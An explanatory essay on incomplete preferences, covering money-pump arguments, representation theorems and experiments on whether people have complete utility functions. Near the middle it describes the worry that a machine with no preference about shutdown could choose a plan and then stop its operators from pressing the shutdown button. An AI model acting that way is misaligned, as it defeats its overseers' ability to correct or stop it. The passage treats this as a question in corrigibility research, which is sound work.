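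Mara's own scores are a counterexample to the premise about small steps. A scores 3 for career and 1 for family. If a version of staying has a career score of 1 and its family score rises slowly from 0, A is better until that family score passes 1. At 1.01, neither world is at least as good as the other. Chang could answer that real values don't have such a sharp cutoff. But if the cutoff is vague, vagueness may explain the whole case.

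That is roughly John Broome's position in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Each way of making it precise would rank A and S, but some would rank A higher and others S, so "A is better than S" is neither true nor false. Broome also argues that definite incomparability can't have vague boundaries. Suppose a version of staying lies near such a boundary, so that it is definitely not better than A, but it is unclear whether A is better than it. Broome thinks that when only one of two things has any claim to be better, it is better. A would then be better than this version, and the case would not be vague. Critics reject that principle, and they have a point, because if incomparability is possible, knowing that S isn't better than A gives Mara no reason to conclude that A is better than S.

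In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Johan Gustafsson discusses a similar choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. He treats incompleteness and indeterminacy as the two standard ways to interpret it.

A simpler possibility is that Mara has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Suppose she thinks A could be anywhere from ten points better than S to ten points worse, and the pay rise is worth one point. She would be almost as unsure whether A+ is better than S as she was about A. The third premise of the small-improvement argument would be unsupported, since A+ might be better than S without her realising it. People sometimes discover what they wanted by thinking longer or by living with a choice. But if Mara knew everything relevant about both lives and still hesitated, it would be hard to say what fact she was missing.

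Someone who has not yet compared two worlds may still have no gap in their preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On that definition, Mara has a gap only if comparing A and S would leave her without a ranking.

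Her preferences could also be more or less firm. *Confidence in preferences* (2019) develops a theory in which more important decisions require more confidence in the preferences behind them. Mara might lean towards S firmly enough to decide which city's newspaper to read, but not firmly enough to refuse the job. Under this theory, she should defer a decision that requires more confidence than she has. Deferring may help her find or form a preference if hers is unknown or unsettled, but it won't produce an answer if the worlds are incomparable in Raz's sense.

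### Expected utility without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), went further and called it perhaps the most questionable of their axioms. He thought that, like the other axioms, it describes people inaccurately, but that it is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. In one of his examples, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the chances are swapped. This person may be unwilling to name the exact chance at which the cocoa and the lottery become equally good, and Aumann saw nothing irrational in that.

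He kept the other axioms, with a weaker continuity condition, and proved that some utility function still gives a strictly preferred lottery a higher expected utility and tied lotteries equal ones. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. For example, the sum of Mara's career and family scores is such a function, although it also ranks pairs that she leaves unranked.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a representation that works in both directions. Their 2004 theorem covers lotteries over any finite set of outcomes, and more generally over any compact metric space. It requires four conditions: reflexivity, transitivity, independence and a form of continuity that allows gaps. Their continuity condition concerns two sequences of lotteries that each approach a limit. If every lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second,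 the first limit must be at least as good as the second. A preference relation meets all four conditions exactly when there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if E<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*] ≥ E<sub>*q*</sub>[*u*] for every *u* in *U*.

Here E<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under *p*. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected value is at least as high for every function in the set.

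The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with finitely many outcomes. Moving from *q* to *p* shifts probability from some outcomes to others. Independence and continuity imply that whether the move is acceptable depends only on the direction of the shift, not on its size or starting point. Transitivity implies that two acceptable shifts combine into another, and continuity ensures that the limit of acceptable shifts is acceptable. The acceptable shifts therefore form a closed convex cone, and every such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the shifts that don't lower expected utility for one utility function, and these functions make up the set *U*.

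Mara's career and family scores form such a set for her four worlds. We could add every weighted average of the two scores to the set without changing the ordering, because a world that scores at least as high as another on both also does so on every weighted average. So *U* isn't unique, although the theorem determines it up to changes that leave every comparison intact.

Using the scores for lotteries requires more information than Mara's rankings of the four worlds provide. A coin toss between A+ and S+ averages 3 for career and 2 for family, compared with 3 and 1 for A. These averages show that the coin toss is better only if the gaps between scores measure how much each improvement matters, as they do for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

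The probabilities may be uncertain too. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) drops completeness from a standard theory in which a person's preferences determine both her probabilities and her utilities. A convex set of expected utilities then represents her preferences, and the value of a prize may depend on the circumstances in which she receives it.

Independence is more controversial when preferences have gaps. Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes contains A and which contains S, and Mara's employer then adds the pay rise to whatever is in the left one. The left envelope offers an even chance of A+ or S+, and the right one an even chance of A or S. Independence implies that the left envelope is better, since it improves each prize. But if Mara learned how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the envelopes, because she would be comparing A+ with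 S or S+ with A. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this problem, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The case for the left envelope seems stronger to anyone who thinks that only the prizes and their chances matter, since Mara doesn't care about the coin. Someone who denies that she must take the left envelope has to reject independence or hold that it matters which result of the toss brings which prize.

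### Filling the gaps

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its rankings and adds one for each remaining pair. With finitely many worlds, we can build the extension by taking two unranked worlds X and Y, putting X above Y, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and repeating until every pair is ranked. This never creates a cycle, because putting X above Y could do so only if Y were already ranked at least as good as X, and then the pair would not have been unranked.

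Mara's ordering has six strict completions. From worst to best, they are:

1. A, A+, S, S+
2. A, S, A+, S+
3. A, S, S+, A+
4. S, A, A+, S+
5. S, A, S+, A+
6. S, S+, A, A+

The last ordering is her colleague Tom's, who cares only about career. Allowing ties between job worlds and staying worlds raises the total to thirteen.

Weighted averages of Mara's two scores produce only four of the six orderings. Orderings 3 and 4 require the pay rise to be worth more in one life than in the other, but it adds one career point in both. With a weight of *w* on career and 1 − *w* on family, the result is ordering 1 when *w* is below 0.4, ordering 2 between 0.4 and 0.5, ordering 5 between 0.5 and two-thirds, and ordering 6 above two-thirds. Extending the ordering to lotteries therefore rules out two completions that the four worlds alone would allow.

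For every unranked pair, some completions rank it one way and some the other, so the rankings common to all completions are exactly the original ones. The full set of completions therefore represents a gappy ordering, even without lotteries. Any single completion adds rankings that the original ordering lacks. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, calls the numbers from a single completion a "weak" utility function, and objects that using one treats a missing preference as a hidden one. To choose a completion, Mara would have to decide how much her father's care is worth in career terms, which she hasn't done.

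### Best and maximal options

Mara can still choose sensibly without completing her ordering. Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which no alternative beats. If all four worlds are available, none is optimal, because no job world is at least as good as every staying world, and no staying world is at least as good as every job world. But A+ and S+ are both maximal, while A and S are not. Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks. If the ass can't rank them, neither is optimal, but both are maximal and either is better than starving.

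An option is maximal if no available option is preferred to it, and best if it is at least as good as every available option. The two coincide when preferences are complete. With gaps, an option can be maximal without being best, so the two standards allow different patterns of choice. Suppose only A and S are available and neither can be ranked against the other, so that both are maximal. Adding A+, which is preferred to A but can't be ranked against S, eliminates A but leaves S. If A and S had been tied for best, A+ would have eliminated both.

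Maximality can be too permissive. Suppose a third option, a part-time remote job, scores 1.8 for both career and family. Neither A nor S beats it on both scores, so it is maximal. But a coin toss between A and S averages 2 on both, so under any weighting of the scores, either A or S beats the remote job. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which excludes the remote job by requiring an option to be best according to at least one utility function in the set.

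When several options are maximal, something other than preference has to settle the choice, and that could be how the options are described. Mara might accept A if she hears it described as a career opportunity but refuse it if she hears it described as leaving her father. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that the usual rule against such reversals assumes complete preferences. Experimenters looking for gaps have also used these reversals as part of their evidence.

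### Two swaps and a loss

Suppose Mara has A+, and a dealer offers to exchange it for S. She may agree, because she doesn't rank S below A+. He then offers her A for S, and she may agree again, because she doesn't rank A below S. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the job abroad with worse pay, though she could have kept the better pay. She ranks this world below the one she started with, even though neither swap gave her a world she ranks below the one she traded for it. Thornley credits this money pump to Chang.

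Mara doesn't want either of these swaps, unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, who wanted every swap. She could refuse one or both, so the dealer can't count on a profit. She might stop after the first swap and keep S. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing".

An agent can avoid the pump by accepting a swap only when it prefers what it would get, and otherwise keeping what it has. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. Mara's committee would have one member who cares about career and one who cares about family. The career member would veto the move from A+ to S, so the pump would never start. Wentworth notes that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preferences, which for Mara is two.

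However, Mara can miss out on improvements by staying put. Suppose she starts with A, and the dealer will let her exchange A for S and then S for A+. Her committee refuses the first swap because her career would suffer, so she doesn't get A+, the same job with better pay.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson agrees that the two-swap pump is too weak, and adds that a rational person would avoid it by taking precautions. If Mara swaps A+ for S, she might then choose A, which is worse than A+, and nothing she could get would be better than A+. So she should keep A+. He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution.

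It needs one more world, A−, the job abroad with pay a little below A's. Mara ranks it below A and can't compare it with S+. She starts with A+ and knows that she will get four offers in turn, with the sequence ending as soon as she accepts one:

1. Exchange A+ for A.
2. Exchange A+ for A−.
3. Exchange A+ for S+.
4. Exchange A+ for S.

She plans by working backwards. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A+ and S, so she might choose either. At the third, she can have S+ for certain, or continue and end up with A+ or S. S is worse than S+, and A+ isn't better than S+, so the cautious choice is to accept S+. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between A− and S+. She can't compare them, so she might choose either. At the first offer, she can have A for certain, or continue and end up with A− or S+. A− is worse than A, and S+ isn't better than A, so the cautious choice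 is again to accept. She gives up A+ for A, though she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

The obvious objection is that she could refuse all four. Gustafsson's answer rests on an argument for caution. Suppose someone makes both swaps in the simpler pump, from A+ to S and then from S to A. She has knowingly accepted a loss for nothing, so at least one swap was a mistake. The second can't have been, because A+ was no longer available and she had no preference between S and A. So the first swap was the mistake. Whether it was a mistake can't depend on what she does later, so it would be a mistake even if she stopped at S.

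The claim that the second swap is not irrational relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, an option's rationality depends only on what can still happen, not on what the person has already turned down. Without it, Mara could say that the second swap was the mistake, because she remembers giving up A+. She could then safely plan to refuse all four offers.

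### Remembering what one gave up

Thornley proposes this kind of memory. Under his rule, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. Once Mara has given up A+ for S, the rule prevents her from taking A. It doesn't force her to act against a preference, because she has no preference for A over S.

Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with a strict preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose Mara turns down X to choose later between Y and Z. With foresight, she would do so only if at least one of them wasn't worse than X. So if the rule excludes Y for being worse than X, Z isn't worse than X. She can't strictly prefer Y to Z, because transitivity would then make Z worse than X too. The proof depends on foresight. If Mara gave up A+ for S, and S unexpectedly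 fell through, leaving only A and A−, the rule would exclude both.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he doubts that it does. He thinks someone at the fourth offer with no preference between A+ and S has no reason to care which one she once planned to take, because she can't get back an option she gave up earlier.

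That is a reasonable objection to the claim that rationality requires agents to follow the rule, but Thornley doesn't need that claim. He is asking whether capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. For that question, it is enough that an agent could follow the rule without giving anything up, and so avoid losses. Gustafsson could be right that rationality doesn't require Mara to remember A+, even if Thornley is right that she can.

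Thornley's larger target is the claim that mathematics already rules gaps out. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite establishes this:

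- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to utility functions, and don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.
- The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

The missing argument would have to be a money pump for completeness, which needs a premise about how agents choose between unranked options. If Mara always accepted swaps between such options, the dealer could exploit her every time, but having a gap in her preferences doesn't commit her to accepting them. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work without it. Gustafsson's separate argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't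 depend on completeness.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. Their example is two friends who must share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy first and the other ranks it last. One friend vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would prefer the result of making the two swaps in turn. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract to give up some vetoes.

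The same thing can happen to Mara. Suppose she has an even chance of starting with A or S. If she has A, someone will offer her S, and if she has S, someone will offer her A+. Her committee vetoes both swaps, so she keeps an even chance of A or S. If it accepted both, she would have an even chance of S or A+, which replaces her chance of A with an equal chance of A+.

If the offers aren't equally frequent, the contract has to be random. Suppose the offer of S arrives only half the time when she has A. She should then accept A+ only half the time when she has S. A quarter of the total probability moves from A to S and another quarter from S to A+, so the chance of S is again unchanged.

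Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones, and that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them.

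Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they may disagree about which offers will come. If the members are separate people, private information can also prevent deals that would benefit everyone, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1980s.

### Choosing whole plans

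The contract improves on the veto rule, but an agent can do as well by planning ahead, without adding any preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent looks at the plans still open to it and discards any that lead to a worse outcome than another plan, along with any tied with a discarded one. It then avoids remaining plans that were worse than some alternative available earlier, and may follow any of the others.

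In the two-swap pump, this excludes ending with A, because the agent could have kept A+, but it allows ending with A+ or S. In Gustafsson's four-offer pump, it excludes A, A− and S, and allows A+ and S+.

Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have planned for, provided it knows what offers will come. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, but they must contain no loop of "at least as good as" comparisons in which one comparison is strict. This is also exactly the condition for a complete extension to exist. A similar result holds under uncertainty when the agent's later plans don't affect the probabilities of events, and with backward induction it holds even when they do. The rule takes account of options no longer available, so Gustafsson could raise the same objection to it as a requirement of rationality. Petersen's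 proofs still show that an agent with gaps can avoid these losses, whether or not rationality requires it to.

In the example of the contract, Mara has four plans:

| If she has A | If she has S | Possible results | Average career | Average family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse S | Refuse A+ | A or S | 2 | 2 |
| Accept S | Accept A+ | S or A+ | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept S | Refuse A+ | S | 1 | 3 |
| Refuse S | Accept A+ | A or A+ | 3.5 | 1 |

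Only the plan to refuse both is worse than another plan. The other three are incomparable, so she can avoid the loss without deciding how career and family compare.

But each of those three plans also fits complete preferences. Accepting both swaps fits an ordering with S between A and A+. Always ending up with S fits one with S at the top, and the last plan fits one with S at the bottom. Refusing both swaps is the only plan that fits no complete ordering that ranks A+ above A, because it would require A to be at least as good as S and S at least as good as A+.

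Wentworth objects to Petersen that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps disappear immediately. Petersen replies that what matters is which plans were permissible before the agent chose. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can predict from its direction where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

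Petersen's reply seems right as an account of what the mule or Mara wants, since picking one of several permissible plans doesn't create a preference for it. But Wentworth is concerned with what the agent will do. Thornley has proposed using gaps to build machines that neither resist nor seek shutdown. Wentworth worries that such a machine could start with no preference about shutdown, choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

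An unexpected offer can make one of Mara's gaps appear to close from outside. If she gives up A+ for S, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers her A, the rule makes her keep S even though she can't compare the two. Petersen proves that this can't happen when the new offers contain only worlds that were already available. When they include others, he proves a limit on how many gaps can close. This limit applies to orderings that divide into separate groups, with every world comparable to all those in its own group and to none outside it. Mara's four worlds divide this way, into the two job worlds and the two staying worlds, so her choice between A+ and S+ always stays open. But adding a world that she ranks below all four, such as losing both the job and her father, would link the groups, and the limit would no longer be guaranteed.

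## Experiments on whether people have one complete utility function

Philosophers can argue that a rational person may have gaps in her preferences without showing that anybody does. Suppose a friend asks Mara every month whether she would rather take the job abroad (A) or stay with her father (S). She answers A in some months and S in others, although nothing in her life has changed. There are at least three explanations:

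- She has a utility function but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it.
- Her ordering is incomplete and doesn't rank A against S, so something other than preference settles each answer.
- She has no ranking until her friend asks, and then makes one up from whatever the question brings to mind.

Each explanation implies a different pattern of answers. Random mistakes should be most common when two options are close, and they shouldn't mostly favour one side. Someone with gaps in her preferences should answer consistently outside those gaps, and may be able to identify them. Someone who makes up rankings on demand should give predictably different answers when the same question is asked differently, even if she feels sure each time.

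### Choosing a bet and pricing it

One way to check whether preferences are stable is to ask for the same preference in two ways. The best-known test pairs a likely win with a long shot. The likely win might be a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1, and the long shot an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between the bets in such pairs and later to price each bet separately. Many chose the likely win but priced the long shot higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they chose the likely win.

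Suppose someone chooses the likely win over the long shot, but prices the likely win at $4 and the long shot at $5. If her prices accurately reflect her preferences, she is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the likely win. By transitivity she prefers the long shot to the likely win, which contradicts her choice.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to eliminate the effect. They suspected, among other things, that students had answered hypothetical questions carelessly. When 44 students made hypothetical choices, they put a higher price on the long shot in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the likely win. When 46 students played for real money, the figure rose to 70 per cent. Students who chose the long shot put a higher price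 on the likely win only about one time in eight.

Random mistakes don't easily explain that lopsidedness. Gaps in preferences explain part of it, since someone who finds any price from $3 to $6 acceptable can easily contradict herself, but they don't explain why she overprices the long shot. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, traced most reversals to this overpricing and only about a tenth to intransitive preferences. They argue that a question about dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar prizes.

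Similar inconsistencies appear without gambling. In an experiment that Cailloux and Destercke describe, one programme would clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 per cent took the complete cleanup. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Someone who thinks the partial cleanup would have to cost $100,000 to match the complete one must prefer the complete one at the actual prices. Only 12 per cent gave answers that implied this preference. People seem to give more weight to the most important feature, here the pollution, when they choose than when they fill in a figure.

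The way options are described can affect people's choices as much as the experimental procedure does. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes for an epidemic expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 people were offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the first, and only 22 per cent chose it.

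The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two groups weren't facing the same options. He reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". The objection applies to this experiment but not to the reversals with bets, because the same people saw the same bets both times.

### Cycles, or changes of mind?

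Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce circular preferences. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5, and each one after it added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and people could be expected to choose the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so there they might choose the likelier win instead. From 18 Harvard students, he picked eight whose early choices suggested such a cycle, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times.

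The students' choices varied from one showing to the next, so Tversky used a version of transitivity for frequencies, called *weak stochastic transitivity*. It requires that anyone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. He reported that several of the students broke this rule. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected his statistical test, and in 1985 they found a significant violation in only one of the eight students.

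*Transitivity of Preferences* (Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, 2011) argued that people can have transitive preferences and still break weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, will choose X over Z at least half the time. Suppose someone's ranking of three films depends on her mood. From best to worst, it is X, Y, Z a third of the time, Y, Z, X a third of the time, and Z, X, Y a third of the time. Her ranking is transitive on every occasion, but over many evenings she chooses X over Y two-thirds of the time, Y over Z two-thirds of the time, and Z over X two-thirds of the time.

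They therefore tested whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed frequencies. If *P*(X, Y) is the probability of choosing X over Y, such a mixture requires, for every three options,

*P*(X, Y) + *P*(Y, Z) − *P*(X, Z) ≤ 1.

In the film example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With up to five options, frequencies that meet this condition always fit some mixture of transitive rankings. Regenwetter and his colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found most of the data compatible with transitive preferences that vary from trial to trial.

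A person with cyclic preferences can also pass this test. If half the time she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the other half she has the reverse preferences, she will choose each option half the time in every pair, and the sum is only 1/2. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has criticised the method for relying on overall frequencies, which can hide patterns like this. So the reanalysis removes most of the evidence for cycles but doesn't prove that people have none.

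According to Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), people in many experiments choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. They may be drawing a fresh ranking each time, in which case they have several utility functions rather than one, and the experimenter sees whichever is in force. But occasional mistakes by someone with a fixed ranking could also produce much of this variation, and it is often impossible to distinguish the two explanations from choice frequencies alone.

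### Why no utility function fits Allais's choices

Allais's lotteries test independence. Kahneman and Tversky gave them to 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979), as hypothetical choices in Israeli currency. In the first problem, 82 per cent preferred a certain 2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 66 per cent chance of 2,400. In the second, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The same people answered both problems, so at least 65 per cent made both majority choices.

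To see why no utility function *u* fits this pair, set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring the certain 2,400 means that

*u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 *u*(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500). But the second choice means that 0.33 *u*(2,500) > 0.34 *u*(2,400). Both can't be true, whatever numbers *u* assigns.

Random mistakes do little to explain these choices. The difference in expected utility between the two options is 0.34 *u*(2,400) − 0.33 *u*(2,500) in both problems. If the chance of a mistake depended only on this difference, about the same share of people should have taken the 2,400 option in each problem, but 82 per cent took it in one and 17 per cent in the other.

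Some people change their minds when they see that their choices conflict with the independence axiom. Savage first chose as Allais predicted, then reversed one choice after redescribing the lotteries as numbered tickets. But when Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, most of those who had violated it kept their choices.

These choices are evidence against expected utility, but not of gaps in people's preferences. Someone could have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and still choose this way, for instance because she gives extra weight to certainty. She could also have a complete ranking of the sums of money, always preferring more to less.

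### Paying to postpone

An experiment that forces people to choose can't directly detect a gap in their preferences, because people who can't rank two options will still pick one. Experimenters have to offer another response, then rule out that people use it because they value the options equally or want to avoid the effort of thinking.

In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), participants could commit at once to either option with a slightly larger prize, or keep both options open for a week without the extra money. As in the small-improvement argument, anyone who found the two tied should have taken the extra money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that people gave up the extra money to wait, and concluded that their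 preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person with a definite preference today might also give up the money if she thought she might feel differently next week.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. At the end, everyone chose again from one randomly selected menu, and one participant in four received the chosen headset and paid any fee. Participants who liked the best headsets equally could have avoided the fee by picking any of them. Postponing was also a poor way to avoid thinking, because they might have to make the choice at the end anyway.

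Of the 154 people in the free group, 35 per cent postponed at least once, and those who did postponed at nearly half the menus on average. The researchers compared two models of the people who postponed. In one, a person maximises a complete ordering. In the other, her ordering has gaps, and she chooses only when one headset ranks above all the rest. The model with gaps was the better fit for 81 per cent of the people who postponed, although it fitted only 30 per cent perfectly.

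Some postponements probably had nothing to do with gaps in people's preferences. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people in the free group postponed at least one of these choices even though there was no other headset to consider. The researchers excluded them, leaving 86 people in that group. They report that including them would have strengthened the main results, but so many postponements of this kind make the others harder to interpret.

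The researchers also tested whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. In the free group, 71 per cent made choices that fitted some complete ordering wherever they did choose, compared with 57 per cent of the 128 people in the forced group. But the free group made fewer choices, which makes consistency easier. Simulated people choosing at random were consistent about 10 per cent of the time on only the menus at which the free group had chosen, and almost never on all 26. Subtracting these rates leaves 61 per cent against 57 per cent, which reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

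A personality questionnaire measuring decisiveness gives better evidence. When people had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47 per cent of the least decisive third. When they could postpone choosing, 72 per cent of the most decisive third and 78 per cent of the least decisive third were fully consistent. This fits the idea that indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and fill them haphazardly when forced to choose. However, in a further experiment with money lotteries, the researchers found no overall difference in consistency between people who were forced to choose and people who were not.

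Another way to separate ties from gaps is to let people pick several items from a menu. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment of this kind, in which stable preferences, with ties or gaps allowed, explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of participants well. For most of those participants, a single ordering fitted best. This is some evidence against the view that people have no ordering until somebody asks, at least for ordinary choices without risk.

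### Letting a coin decide

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) used two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. Participants picked a winning colour, and drawing it paid €15. They knew the number of balls of each colour in the first urn but not in the second. Over 21 questions, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Each time, participants could choose either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

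Despite its wording, the middle option can reveal a gap in someone's preferences. If someone thinks the unknown urn is exactly as good as a known urn with 45 winning balls, she must prefer a known urn with 50 to the unknown urn, and the unknown urn to a known urn with 40. A tie can therefore explain ticking the middle option once, but not several times. About half the participants ticked it more than once. In another experiment, where a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone did, though lazy or careless people should have done so just as often.

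Someone with complete preferences might also choose the coin toss for its own sake, as a hedge against picking the wrong urn. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a follow-up that offered the random device at a small price. Someone who wants to randomise should pay a little for it, while someone who merely can't rank the urns has no reason to. Among the people who had ticked the middle option repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted either description. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear evidence of gaps.

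Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, doubted that willingness to pay could separate the two so clearly, and designed a test that needs weaker assumptions. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. They compared each bet with lotteries that offered a known chance of the same prize, and could name a range of chances for which a coin flip would decide between the bet and the lottery. They could also mix the two bets.

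Suppose someone names a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. If her preferences are complete, then for each bet she must like a coin toss between that bet and a 55 per cent lottery at least as much as the lottery alone. If she likes hedging, she should also like an equal mixture of the two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the mixture gives her a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize, halfway between 50 and 55. She would then have to like a 52.5 per cent chance at least as much as a 55 per cent chance, so a taste for hedging can't explain her answers.

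Many choices in the experiment fitted ordinary expected utility. The rest almost never fitted the common models of caution about unknown odds, and often didn't fit any complete preferences in the broad class the researchers considered. Participants tended to take longer when they named a range, which suggests they were making an effort.

The gaps in people's preferences in these experiments come from their beliefs. Everyone wants the prize but has trouble working out which bet is more likely to win it. A person could have a complete utility function over outcomes and still behave this way. Mara, however, could know exactly how both lives would turn out and still not rank them.

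### Answering "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for incompleteness in tastes as well as beliefs. Their 639 online participants compared gambles that paid one sum if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and another if it wasn't. For each pair, they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say that they didn't know. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from her rankings and predicted what she would prefer in a question she hadn't faced. Her payment depended on that prediction. The algorithm left out any question she had answered with "I don't know", so she had a reason not to guess.

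Thirty-nine per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know which gamble they preferred. But they gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and the person who gave it most often did so in 17 out of 50. People distinguished not knowing from a tie. When a question compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said that they didn't know. The gambles they couldn't rank were also further apart than those they called tied. Participants took 10.5 seconds on average to say that they didn't know and 8.8 seconds to state a preference. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people used the answer to save effort.

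Doubts about the odds explained few of the gaps in people's preferences. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore seem to be in people's attitudes to risk.

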